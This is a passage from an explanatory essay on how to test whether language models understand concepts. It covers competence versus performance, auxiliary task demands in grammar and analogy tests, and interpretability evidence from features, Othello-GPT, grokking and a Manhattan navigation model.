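where t is the person's level of the trait, b_i is how strongly the question reflects it, a_i is a constant and e_i is random noise. Researchers can estimate a_i and b_i separately for people and for language models. If the values differ, the same total score doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

Personality tests can mislead when given to AI models. Many include pairs of opposite statements, so a model that gives the same reply to every statement scores near the middle of the scale, where the average person is. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and design new tests for them. That seems too sweeping for exams with right and wrong answers, since a correct answer is correct whoever gives it. But their method would help show which exam questions still predict a model's other abilities.

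In practice, nobody has a list of the misreadings in F_l. Teachers have had centuries to learn how pupils go wrong, and pupils change slowly, whereas models change every few months. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on rules with chains of exceptions, such as conditions for eligibility. In the hardest case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declared a person ineligible on all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. Several of the paper's results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and software. An exam that catches every common misreading in one model may therefore miss those of its successor, so the exam's designers would have to keep looking for new mistakes.

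### A rule about inference

The framework defines understanding as f = f*, with no reference to brains, experience, human methods or human mistakes. A machine that labelled every string in X correctly would understand the concept, even if it were a lookup table. The definition is therefore lenient about how a machine arrives at its labels, although it can look strict because the argument compares models with people throughout and describes potemkins as nonhuman patterns of misunderstanding. It is very demanding about accuracy, since one wrong label anywhere in X is enough to fail, and hardly anyone who understands haiku could label every poem correctly.

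Vafa's other work fits this reading. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* reports that he judges understanding by whether a system has a stable world model that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions. He and his colleagues trained a model on routes through Manhattan, and it gave correct directions 99% of the time. The map they reconstructed from its answers included nonexistent roads and diagonal routes across the grid. They found that the model lacked a coherent map, which is something a machine could have.

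The ways people misunderstand a concept matter only for what we can infer from an exam. In the leap-year example, the model and the person who accepts every fourth year have both misunderstood the concept, and the model's misunderstanding is no worse for being less human, but the exam catches only the person's. The argument doesn't support requiring a model's errors to look human before we say it understands. Anyone who concludes that a model understands because it passed a human exam is making an assumption about F_l, and would need to check it by testing the model on other uses of the concept or finding out which misreadings could pass.

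## How to tell a lack of understanding from an obstacle in the test

Bad test scores can mislead, as can good ones. A student who knows the material may panic in an exam and fail, while another who knows nothing may pass by copying from a neighbour. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't assume human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

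Psychologists who test people consider both that someone can score well without the tested competence and that someone can score badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test language models mostly consider only the first possibility. These researchers check whether a good score came from a trick, but accept a bad score as proof that the model lacks the competence. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, meaning anything outside the tested competence that lowers the score.

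*Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) judges human and ChatGPT failures by different standards. It asked ChatGPT and fifteen advanced students of English to interpret one sentence with clauses nested inside each other. The students gave the right answer 73.3% of the time and did better than ChatGPT. The paper attributes human failures on such sentences to performance limits rather than ignorance of grammar, but it treats ChatGPT's failure as support for the view that only humans have language. Even if it had applied the same standard to both, a test of fifteen people on one sentence would be weak evidence for that view.

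### Three kinds of obstacle

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. One is a task demand, something extra that the test requires. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

Another obstacle is a limit on computation at test time. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't work through a long series of steps that each depend on the last. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation and gives it somewhere to keep the results, much as pen and paper help a student who can't do a sum in her head.

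Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, measured the effect by interrupting models partway through their reasoning. They stopped Qwen3-32B after the first 10% of its reasoning on each of 500 mathematics problems. An answer forced at that point was right 34% of the time. They also let the model continue freely eight times from the same point, and on 70% of the problems at least six of the eight attempts were right. On the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the forced answer was 50, while all eight free attempts gave the correct −50. Wang and Zhu say that the model knows the answer before it can say it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the free attempts also had time to finish the calculation, but it does show that the forced answers underestimated what the model could do.

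The remaining kind of obstacle is interference, where one process inside the network disrupts another that would have given the right answer. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. In a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), memorised answers kept disrupting the results after a general method had formed. Interference is hard to establish from answers alone, so anyone who uses it to excuse a failure usually needs evidence from inside the system.

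### Asking a model about grammar

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used 13 freely available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one version, they showed the model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was more grammatical. They presented each pair in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever sentence came first.

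In the other version they asked nothing. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and adding the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole sentence:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

The model succeeded if the grammatical sentence had the higher total. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, so the effects of sentence length and word rarity mostly cancel out.

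Models generally did better on this measure than when they were asked the question directly. When asked directly, models from two of the five families did little better than chance. Across all the models, the gap tended to shrink as size increased, though it stayed fairly flat in those two families. The statistical evidence for the trend in grammar was modest (p = 0.046), but Hu and Frank found a clearer version of the trend in a test of next-word prediction. A wrong answer to an explicit question was therefore weaker evidence of ignorance in a small model than in a large one.

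Whether the explicit question is an obstacle or part of the competence depends on which ability is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that having to comment on sentences is an extra demand in a test of sensitivity to grammar. But correcting a pupil's essay consists mostly of commenting on sentences, so the question belongs in a test of that ability. The probabilities also don't show how the model tells the sentences apart. It might rely on a general rule of agreement or on many narrower patterns involving words like "child" and "has".

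These models date from early 2024 or before, and none had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how today's chatbots would answer the question. The direct measure also can't be used on many leading models. Hu and Frank had to leave out commercial systems because the companies didn't release the probabilities it requires.

### Nested sentences

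In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences, which compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With a phrase like that included, all four did worse than chance when the noun the inner verb had to agree with was singular and the other two were plural. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in Italian, in which people also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance.

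However, the people and the models had not taken the same test, because the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen gave two versions of a later model, Chinchilla, some similar guidance by putting a few example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the version with 70 billion beat them on almost every type of sentence. Both improved considerably with eight examples.

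Two example sentences are far too few to have taught the models English agreement from nothing, and they contained less information than the instructions people had received. The examples could have suggested a shortcut that happened to work, but the models also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen, which makes a simple shortcut less likely. Lampinen's experiment shows that the original comparison didn't justify a general claim that people can handle such sentences and models of this type can't. Chinchilla is a different and much larger model than GPT-2, though, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 had the competence all along.

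A more basic objection is that a language model has no underlying competence that its performance fails to show. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses the example "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Linguists usually attribute people's difficulty with this sentence to limited working memory, not to a gap in their grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current language models handle such sentences, and so no reason to excuse their failures in the same way.

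Later results count against this for models that reason before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on 360 sentences with up to six levels of nesting. As the nesting deepened, accuracy fell and the models relied more on plausibility, so they did worse when the sentence described something unlikely. Reasoning models were more accurate, but in their written steps they still sometimes chose a plausible reading over the grammatical one, as people do when they accept an invalid syllogism because they believe its conclusion.

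People do not set a very high standard here, and newer models no longer fail as GPT-2 did. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) found that GPT-4 was highly accurate with three or four levels of embedding, while people have great difficulty with more than one. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen that current models generally surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they keep perfect access to a long stretch of text.

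### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In one type of letter puzzle, abcd changes to abce and the solver has to change ijkl in the same way. Most people answer ijkm. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as students or better on most puzzles of this type, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. Critics suspected that the model was relying on the familiar order of the alphabet. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a way to check for this kind of reliance by changing an arbitrary convention, for instance by asking the system to add in base 9 instead of base 10. A system with a general procedure should do about equally well after the change, while one with habits fitted to the usual convention should do worse.

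In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the order of the alphabet and printed the new order above each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% and GPT-4 solved 45%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already offered another explanation for this kind of drop. They argued that a solver has to count to find each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. They used an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n, taken from Hodel and West (2023), *Response*, in puzzles that moved one or two places along it. When GPT-4 could write and run short programs, it used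 them to look up the positions and was about as accurate as people.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that a person can see which letter follows b without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also checked that GPT-4 could use the new alphabets. It named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time, but it failed many of the analogies.

Tests of newer models have settled part of the dispute. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of these models 1,200 of the puzzles each. The table also shows people's results on the two-place puzzles from the earlier research.

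| Solver | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

Only one of the five language models still did worse than people on these puzzles, so it is no longer true that language models in general fail them. The puzzles use a single scrambled alphabet that has been public since 2023, so a new alphabet would be a better test of how general the ability is.

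### What the study of animals adds

Psychologists who study animals have argued about such cases for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His terrier could open a garden gate, which looked like insight to anyone who hadn't watched the dog learn to do it by accident. People who quote the canon against language models often leave out Morgan's later qualification that it doesn't rule out the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

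The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that caution about ascribing humanlike characteristics to animals had become a prejudice. He used the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see these characteristics in animals that have them. He argued partly that when closely related species behave alike, similar mental processes are the simplest explanation. That argument does not support claims about language models, which share no ancestor with us. But his more general point, that wrongly denying an ability is as much a mistake as wrongly ascribing one, also applies to them.

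Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" describes a double error: defining a mental ability by the human version of it, and then exaggerating how good the human version is. Someone who says that real analogical reasoning works whatever the surface details should look at how people did. When Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles required three further adjustments, such as reversing the order or ignoring extra letters, people solved only 26% of them. (Buckner's error concerns definitions and standards, so it differs from mechanistic chauvinism, which dismisses a competence only because its mechanism isn't human.)

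The practical remedy is species-fair testing, in which each species faces comparable auxiliary demands. An animal may recognise itself in a mirror but not touch the mark it sees on its body, because it doesn't care about the mark. A fair comparison may require different procedures. A person solving a letter puzzle can keep glancing back at the printed alphabet, while a model that has to answer at once can't do anything quite like that. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice on both kinds of bias: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

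### When an excuse is legitimate

Someone could use this reasoning to excuse any failure. Competence is what a system could do under ideal conditions, and if the conditions are ideal enough, any system could do anything. A defender of LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, might say that it understands gravity perfectly and fails when asked about a fall of two and a half seconds only because that entry is missing.

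An excuse has to meet three conditions to avoid this. Millière and Rathkopf state the first two, and their examples suggest the third:

1. The factor is independent of the competence being tested.
2. The factor demonstrably lowers performance.
3. Removing the factor restores success, without supplying the competence in the process.

LOOK-UP's missing entry meets only the second condition. Adding the entry would produce the right answer, but only by supplying that answer.

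GPT-4's failures in the scrambled alphabet are a harder case. The competence being tested is the ability to see how one string has changed and make the corresponding change to another, and the proposed obstacle is counting.

Counting meets the first condition. A person could see that two changes are alike and still lose count of the letters. Millière and Rathkopf point out that even someone who never numbers the letters has to keep track of how many steps to take.

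The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Like people, GPT-4 did worse when the puzzles moved two places instead of one. Even when it could use programs, it got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a two-place step. It used a program to measure the step only in the puzzle it got right. But trouble with counting is a poor explanation for its errors on one-place puzzles, because GPT-4 could reliably name the next letter.

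On the third condition, GPT-4 did succeed again, but Webb and colleagues had changed two things at once. They told the plain version of GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with programs could also write out its reasoning. The improvement could have come from the programs, the reasoning or both, and separating them would require a test of GPT-4 with written reasoning but no programs. The programs may also have made the analogy itself easier. Lewis and Mitchell had scrambled the alphabet to remove familiar patterns, but the programs turned the strange sequences of letters into ordinary runs of numbers.

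So GPT-4's low score was weak evidence that it couldn't reason by analogy, since it did much better in other conditions. But Webb and colleagues didn't establish that counting was the obstacle. The evidence from GPT-5.4 is clearer. On the one-place puzzles, it made 64 errors in 600 at low reasoning effort and five at high effort. The model and puzzles were the same, and more reasoning gives a model no information about the alphabet, so limited computation is a legitimate excuse for most of the 64 errors. Long and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 at only one setting, so its 29.5% counts against it until somebody shows that a different setting, or another change that meets the three conditions, restores its success.

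A failure is stronger evidence that a system lacks a competence when competent systems rarely fail the same test. Suppose a system is equally likely to have the competence or lack it, systems that lack it fail 95% of the time, and an awkward format makes competent systems fail 40% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that the system lacks the competence from 50% to about 70% (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.40). If a better format reduces the failure rate of competent systems to 5%, a failure raises that probability to 95%. Removing obstacles can keep a competent system from being misjudged, but it also makes the remaining failures much stronger evidence that a system lacks the competence.

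Sometimes the supposed obstacle is part of the competence being tested. In the stories about Mary and the mouldy crisps, some models judged her behaviour much more accurately after a reminder of what she knew. The reminder is fair if the test is meant to measure only reasoning from a stated belief. If the test is also meant to measure whether a model notices that Mary's beliefs matter, the reminder removes part of the test, and the original failure should count.

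Anyone who blames a feature of the test for a system's failures should also consider whether that feature contributed to its successes. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders. If the order caused the five failures, it may also have produced some of the 18 successes.

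GPT-4's failure on Lewis and Mitchell's number grids is more damaging. The task was to fill a gap in a grid of digits that followed a rule. GPT-4 solved 81% of the grids when the gap was in the bottom right corner and 48% when it could be anywhere, while people did slightly better when the gap could be anywhere (77% against 72%). In a separate check GPT-4 located the gap correctly nine times out of nine, so it hadn't misread the layout. It did have to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a defender could have tested whether that was the obstacle. Without such a test, it was reasonable to conclude that GPT-4's ability to complete these grids depended partly on where the gap was. That conclusion applied to GPT-4 answering immediately, and anyone planning to use it that way had reason to care about the failure whatever its cause.

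## What internal structure can show

Researchers can look inside a system as well as test it, and some people say that a system understands a subject if its internal organisation captures how the parts of the subject are connected, even if no person would organise them that way. LOOK-UP and Block's conversation machine both fail this criterion because each contains only a list. Block's Martians could pass, and so could a computer. The criterion is lenient in the functional sense, but it requires more than good answers.

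*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp connections. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding by what the system connects.

| Tier | What the system connects | Internal structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing or property | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge |
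| State of the world | Things and properties, as they happen to be related | Links between features, or a representation that changes as the world does | The position in a board game |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through the rule behind them | A circuit | Addition on a circle |

Beckmann and Queloz apply these tiers to individual mechanisms rather than to whole models. A language model may apply a general rule to one question and repeat a memorised sentence in answer to the next, so anyone who says it understands has to say which task they mean.

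### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A text can name the Golden Gate Bridge or describe it as the orange bridge in San Francisco, in any of hundreds of languages. Some models also accept photographs of it as input. A network can predict what comes next more easily if it treats all of these alike, so training favours a single internal state that responds to all of them.

A network processes its input in layers. The activity of one layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more active the feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers also use "feature" for the thing represented, here the bridge itself. A layer can hold more features than it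 has neurons if their directions are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. Because of superposition, activating one feature slightly activates others, and no single neuron stands for the bridge.

To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's activity. Its own middle layer is much wider, but it incurs a penalty unless most of the units there stay at or near zero. Each unit then tends to correspond to one feature, and researchers find out which by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in this way. Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of the one for the bridge:

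- Sensitivity: does the feature respond whenever the bridge comes up? It responded to names, descriptions, several languages and images.
- Specificity: does it respond only to the bridge? Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it strongly, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.
- Causal effect: does the rest of the network respond to it? The researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none. Now it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

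A good image classifier could pass the first two tests, so the third matters most. But that test raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level no ordinary conversation reaches. The result shows that the feature can turn Claude's answers towards the bridge, but not what it contributes to a normal answer. Suppressing the feature while Claude answers an ordinary question about San Francisco would test that more directly.

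A feature that detects a single bridge would hardly be a concept if it were connected to nothing else. Beckmann and Queloz add that a network's weights (the adjustable numbers) can link features, so that activity in the bridge feature also activates one for San Francisco. They treat such stored links as the simplest form of understanding the state of the world. However, the links stay fixed after training, so they don't update when the world changes.

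### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version without any games that opened with C5, which make up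 a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score from a layer's activity:

score = w·x + b.

Here x is the list of activity numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activity number by its weight, adds the results, and adds b. If a layer had only two neurons, with x = (0.8, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. A positive score means the probe classifies the property as present, and a negative score means absent. Researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples without changing the network, then test the probe on games that weren't among those examples. A square has three possible states, so a probe for a square calculates a score for each and picks the state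 with the highest score.

Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got at least 20% of squares wrong on Othello-GPT, not much better than their 27% error on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which are small networks themselves, reduced the error to 1.7%. A probe that powerful might have computed the board itself from some record of the moves. But it still got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so Othello-GPT must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

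Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. They trained new probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, and a single weighted sum of those two features can't account for the switch. With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The network had a simple representation of the board all along, but it was based on whose turn it was rather than on the colours a spectator would use.

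A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity, as in the imagined experiment with Anna's key. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activity until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any legal moves it missed and any illegal moves it included. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. On boards that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues did as well with a simpler method, adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity.

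The impossible boards are the strongest part of this evidence because they can't have occurred in training, so the network can't have been relying on memorized games that were similar. It was using an internal representation that worked as a board to choose moves, at least most of the time, though late in a game it often seems to use shortcuts.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle, where 0 comes after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full circle of 113, so the answer is 13. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It learned the following method, which nobody had programmed:

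1. Turn each number into an angle. If one full circle is 113 steps, 55 becomes about 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes about 226.2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. Combine the two rotations, using the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The total here is 401.4 degrees, the same position as 41.4 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle does that.
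3. For each candidate answer c, rotate back by c and take the cosine. The result is 1 if the rotation ends exactly where it started, and less otherwise.

The network does this at several speeds. At frequency k each number goes round the circle k times as fast, so the candidate c scores

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

and the network adds up the scores for all its frequencies.

One frequency would not be enough. At k = 1 the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but its neighbour 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. At a higher frequency such as k = 40, 12 drops to −0.61, but 61 scores 0.998. Each frequency has its own near misses. Only the correct answer scores high at every frequency, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates it from the rest. The main network in the paper used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table weights all five equally, which is a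 simplification.

| Frequency k | Candidate 13 | Candidate 12 | Candidate 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

No wrong candidate gets a higher total than 29, so the correct answer wins easily.

Few explanations of a network account for as much of its behavior as this one. Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing parts of the network's output. Without the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. With only those frequencies, it did slightly better than with its full output, so the rest had been mostly noise.

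The network's history is just as informative. It soon answered every training question correctly and failed on nearly all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. One of them had discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Nanda and colleagues found three phases:

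- Memorisation (the first 1,400 passes). The network stored the training answers and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400). Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage, even on questions the network had already memorised, so it was gradually switching to the circular method. Its answers to new questions were still poor.
- Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000). The memorised answers faded and accuracy on new questions shot up.

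The network progressed beyond memorising because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours a compact method over a long list of answers. Without this penalty or something similar, it never did. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a network of a different design and uses a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how such frequencies reliably emerge from random starting weights.

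Near the end of circuit formation, a test on new questions would not have detected a method that was already largely in place. A test can also be too lenient. A table of all 12,769 answers would score as well as the finished network, but by Beckmann and Queloz's criterion only the network understands, because it contains the rule that connects the answers.

Its understanding is very narrow, though. A person who understands this kind of addition could apply it to a clock with 12 hours, but the network cannot take the size of the circle as an input. Beckmann and Queloz call such understanding crystallised, meaning that the rule is general but fixed once training ends. They contrast it with finding a new rule on the spot, which they thought language models were weak at, judging from their results on the ARC puzzles. Later models have mostly solved ARC-AGI-2.

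### The map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Manhattan routes mentioned earlier. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. Some networks learned from the shortest or nearly shortest routes, and others from random walks through the city. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal.

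A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model (an internal representation of how a domain is arranged and how it changes) than it may sound. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, will make a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are hardly ever full.

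They therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The true map would score 1, but the network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and those trained on shortest and near-shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others needed flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional random errors. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%.

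In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity when the taxi was there at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the map included streets, they activated the direction in the network's activity that represented one intersection, fed in a move, and recorded which other intersections' directions grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing its represented position with one next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network usually chose the turn that reached the destination from the new position.

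If the map was good, something else must have caused the errors. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in superposition, so they interfere with one another. On long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there. A map drawn from the routes can't show whether the errors come from a bad internal map or from losing track of the taxi's position on a good one.

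This is the kind of interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe, and there is internal evidence for it, which is needed before it can excuse the network's errors. How far it excuses them depends on what is being claimed about the network. Beckmann and colleagues tested the network on rides that were mostly much longer than those in its training. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of these rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. That supports the claim that the network has a usable map, but it doesn't show that the network can navigate, because keeping track of one's position is part of navigating, and the researchers did some of that for it. Even with this help, the network failed on 28% of rides with frequent detours.

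The same methods confirm the original verdict that the networks trained on shortest and near-shortest routes lacked a good map. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections, respectively, met the nine-in-ten standard. Both networks had nearly the same task as the random-walk network and gave legal turns about as often, so a score for legal turns couldn't have shown which network had a map.

### The orbits of planets

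A different objection is that a network may represent positions accurately without having the law that explains them. Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained that shape with a force that also accounts for falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had made the same advance.

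Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' positions. It did this well, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using a small set of examples. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network organised around this law should need only a few examples to get other forces right. But this network's predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's, and it differed between groups of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned separate heuristics instead of a single law.

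The experiment is a good reason to deny that the network understood gravity, but it is less clear that the network failed to understand orbits. The network had to predict only positions, which Kepler did without Newton's concept of force. People would normally say that Kepler understood a good deal about planets, so the verdict depends on whether the question is about understanding orbits or gravity. The method also tests what a network learns easily next, which may differ from what it was using before. Scientists who hope that a model trained on data will lead them to new laws, though, care about what it learns next.

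Vafa and colleagues applied a similar method to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. The networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, not by the full position. Such grouping doesn't show that a network has nothing more detailed, though it seems to conflict with the probes that read every square. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network, alongside its accurate map. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. This helped when the network mistook one intersection for another, because a turn that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the real one too.

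### Information that a network doesn't use

Probes can find information that plays no part in what a network does. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections almost perfectly from the taxi network's activity. They point out that they haven't shown the network uses this layout, but they did show that it uses an internal compass pointing towards the destination. When they turned the compass north or south, the taxi followed, and when they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

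An intervention also shows only that the network uses the information for the task tested. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can form a representation from what they have just read and then fail to use it when a task requires it.

Even a state that a system uses may not amount to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a well-informed observer could find jet streams in a computer model of the climate, although nobody would say the model understands jet streams. Part of their reply is that changing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves. That reply is weaker than it looks, because changing the winds that make up a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated weather.

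They also reply that linear probes can read the whole board, although the network could have stored it in a form too complex for such simple probes to read. They add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so the whole arrangement resembles the board, but they admit that nobody has yet shown that Othello-GPT uses this arrangement.

Beckmann and Queloz also look at how the network relates the squares to one another. In the version trained on random games, a predicted move depended only on the squares that made it legal. In a version trained on championship games, it also depended on distant squares, as an expert's move would. They take this as a sign that the network grasps the board as a system.

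The championship version is a poor example of understanding the board, however. Li and colleagues found that its preferred move was illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often as for the version trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues found that it usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same position, and that it failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it. The random-game version did well on both of these tests. Depending on more of the board may have helped the championship version imitate experts, but it didn't make its representation of the board more coherent.

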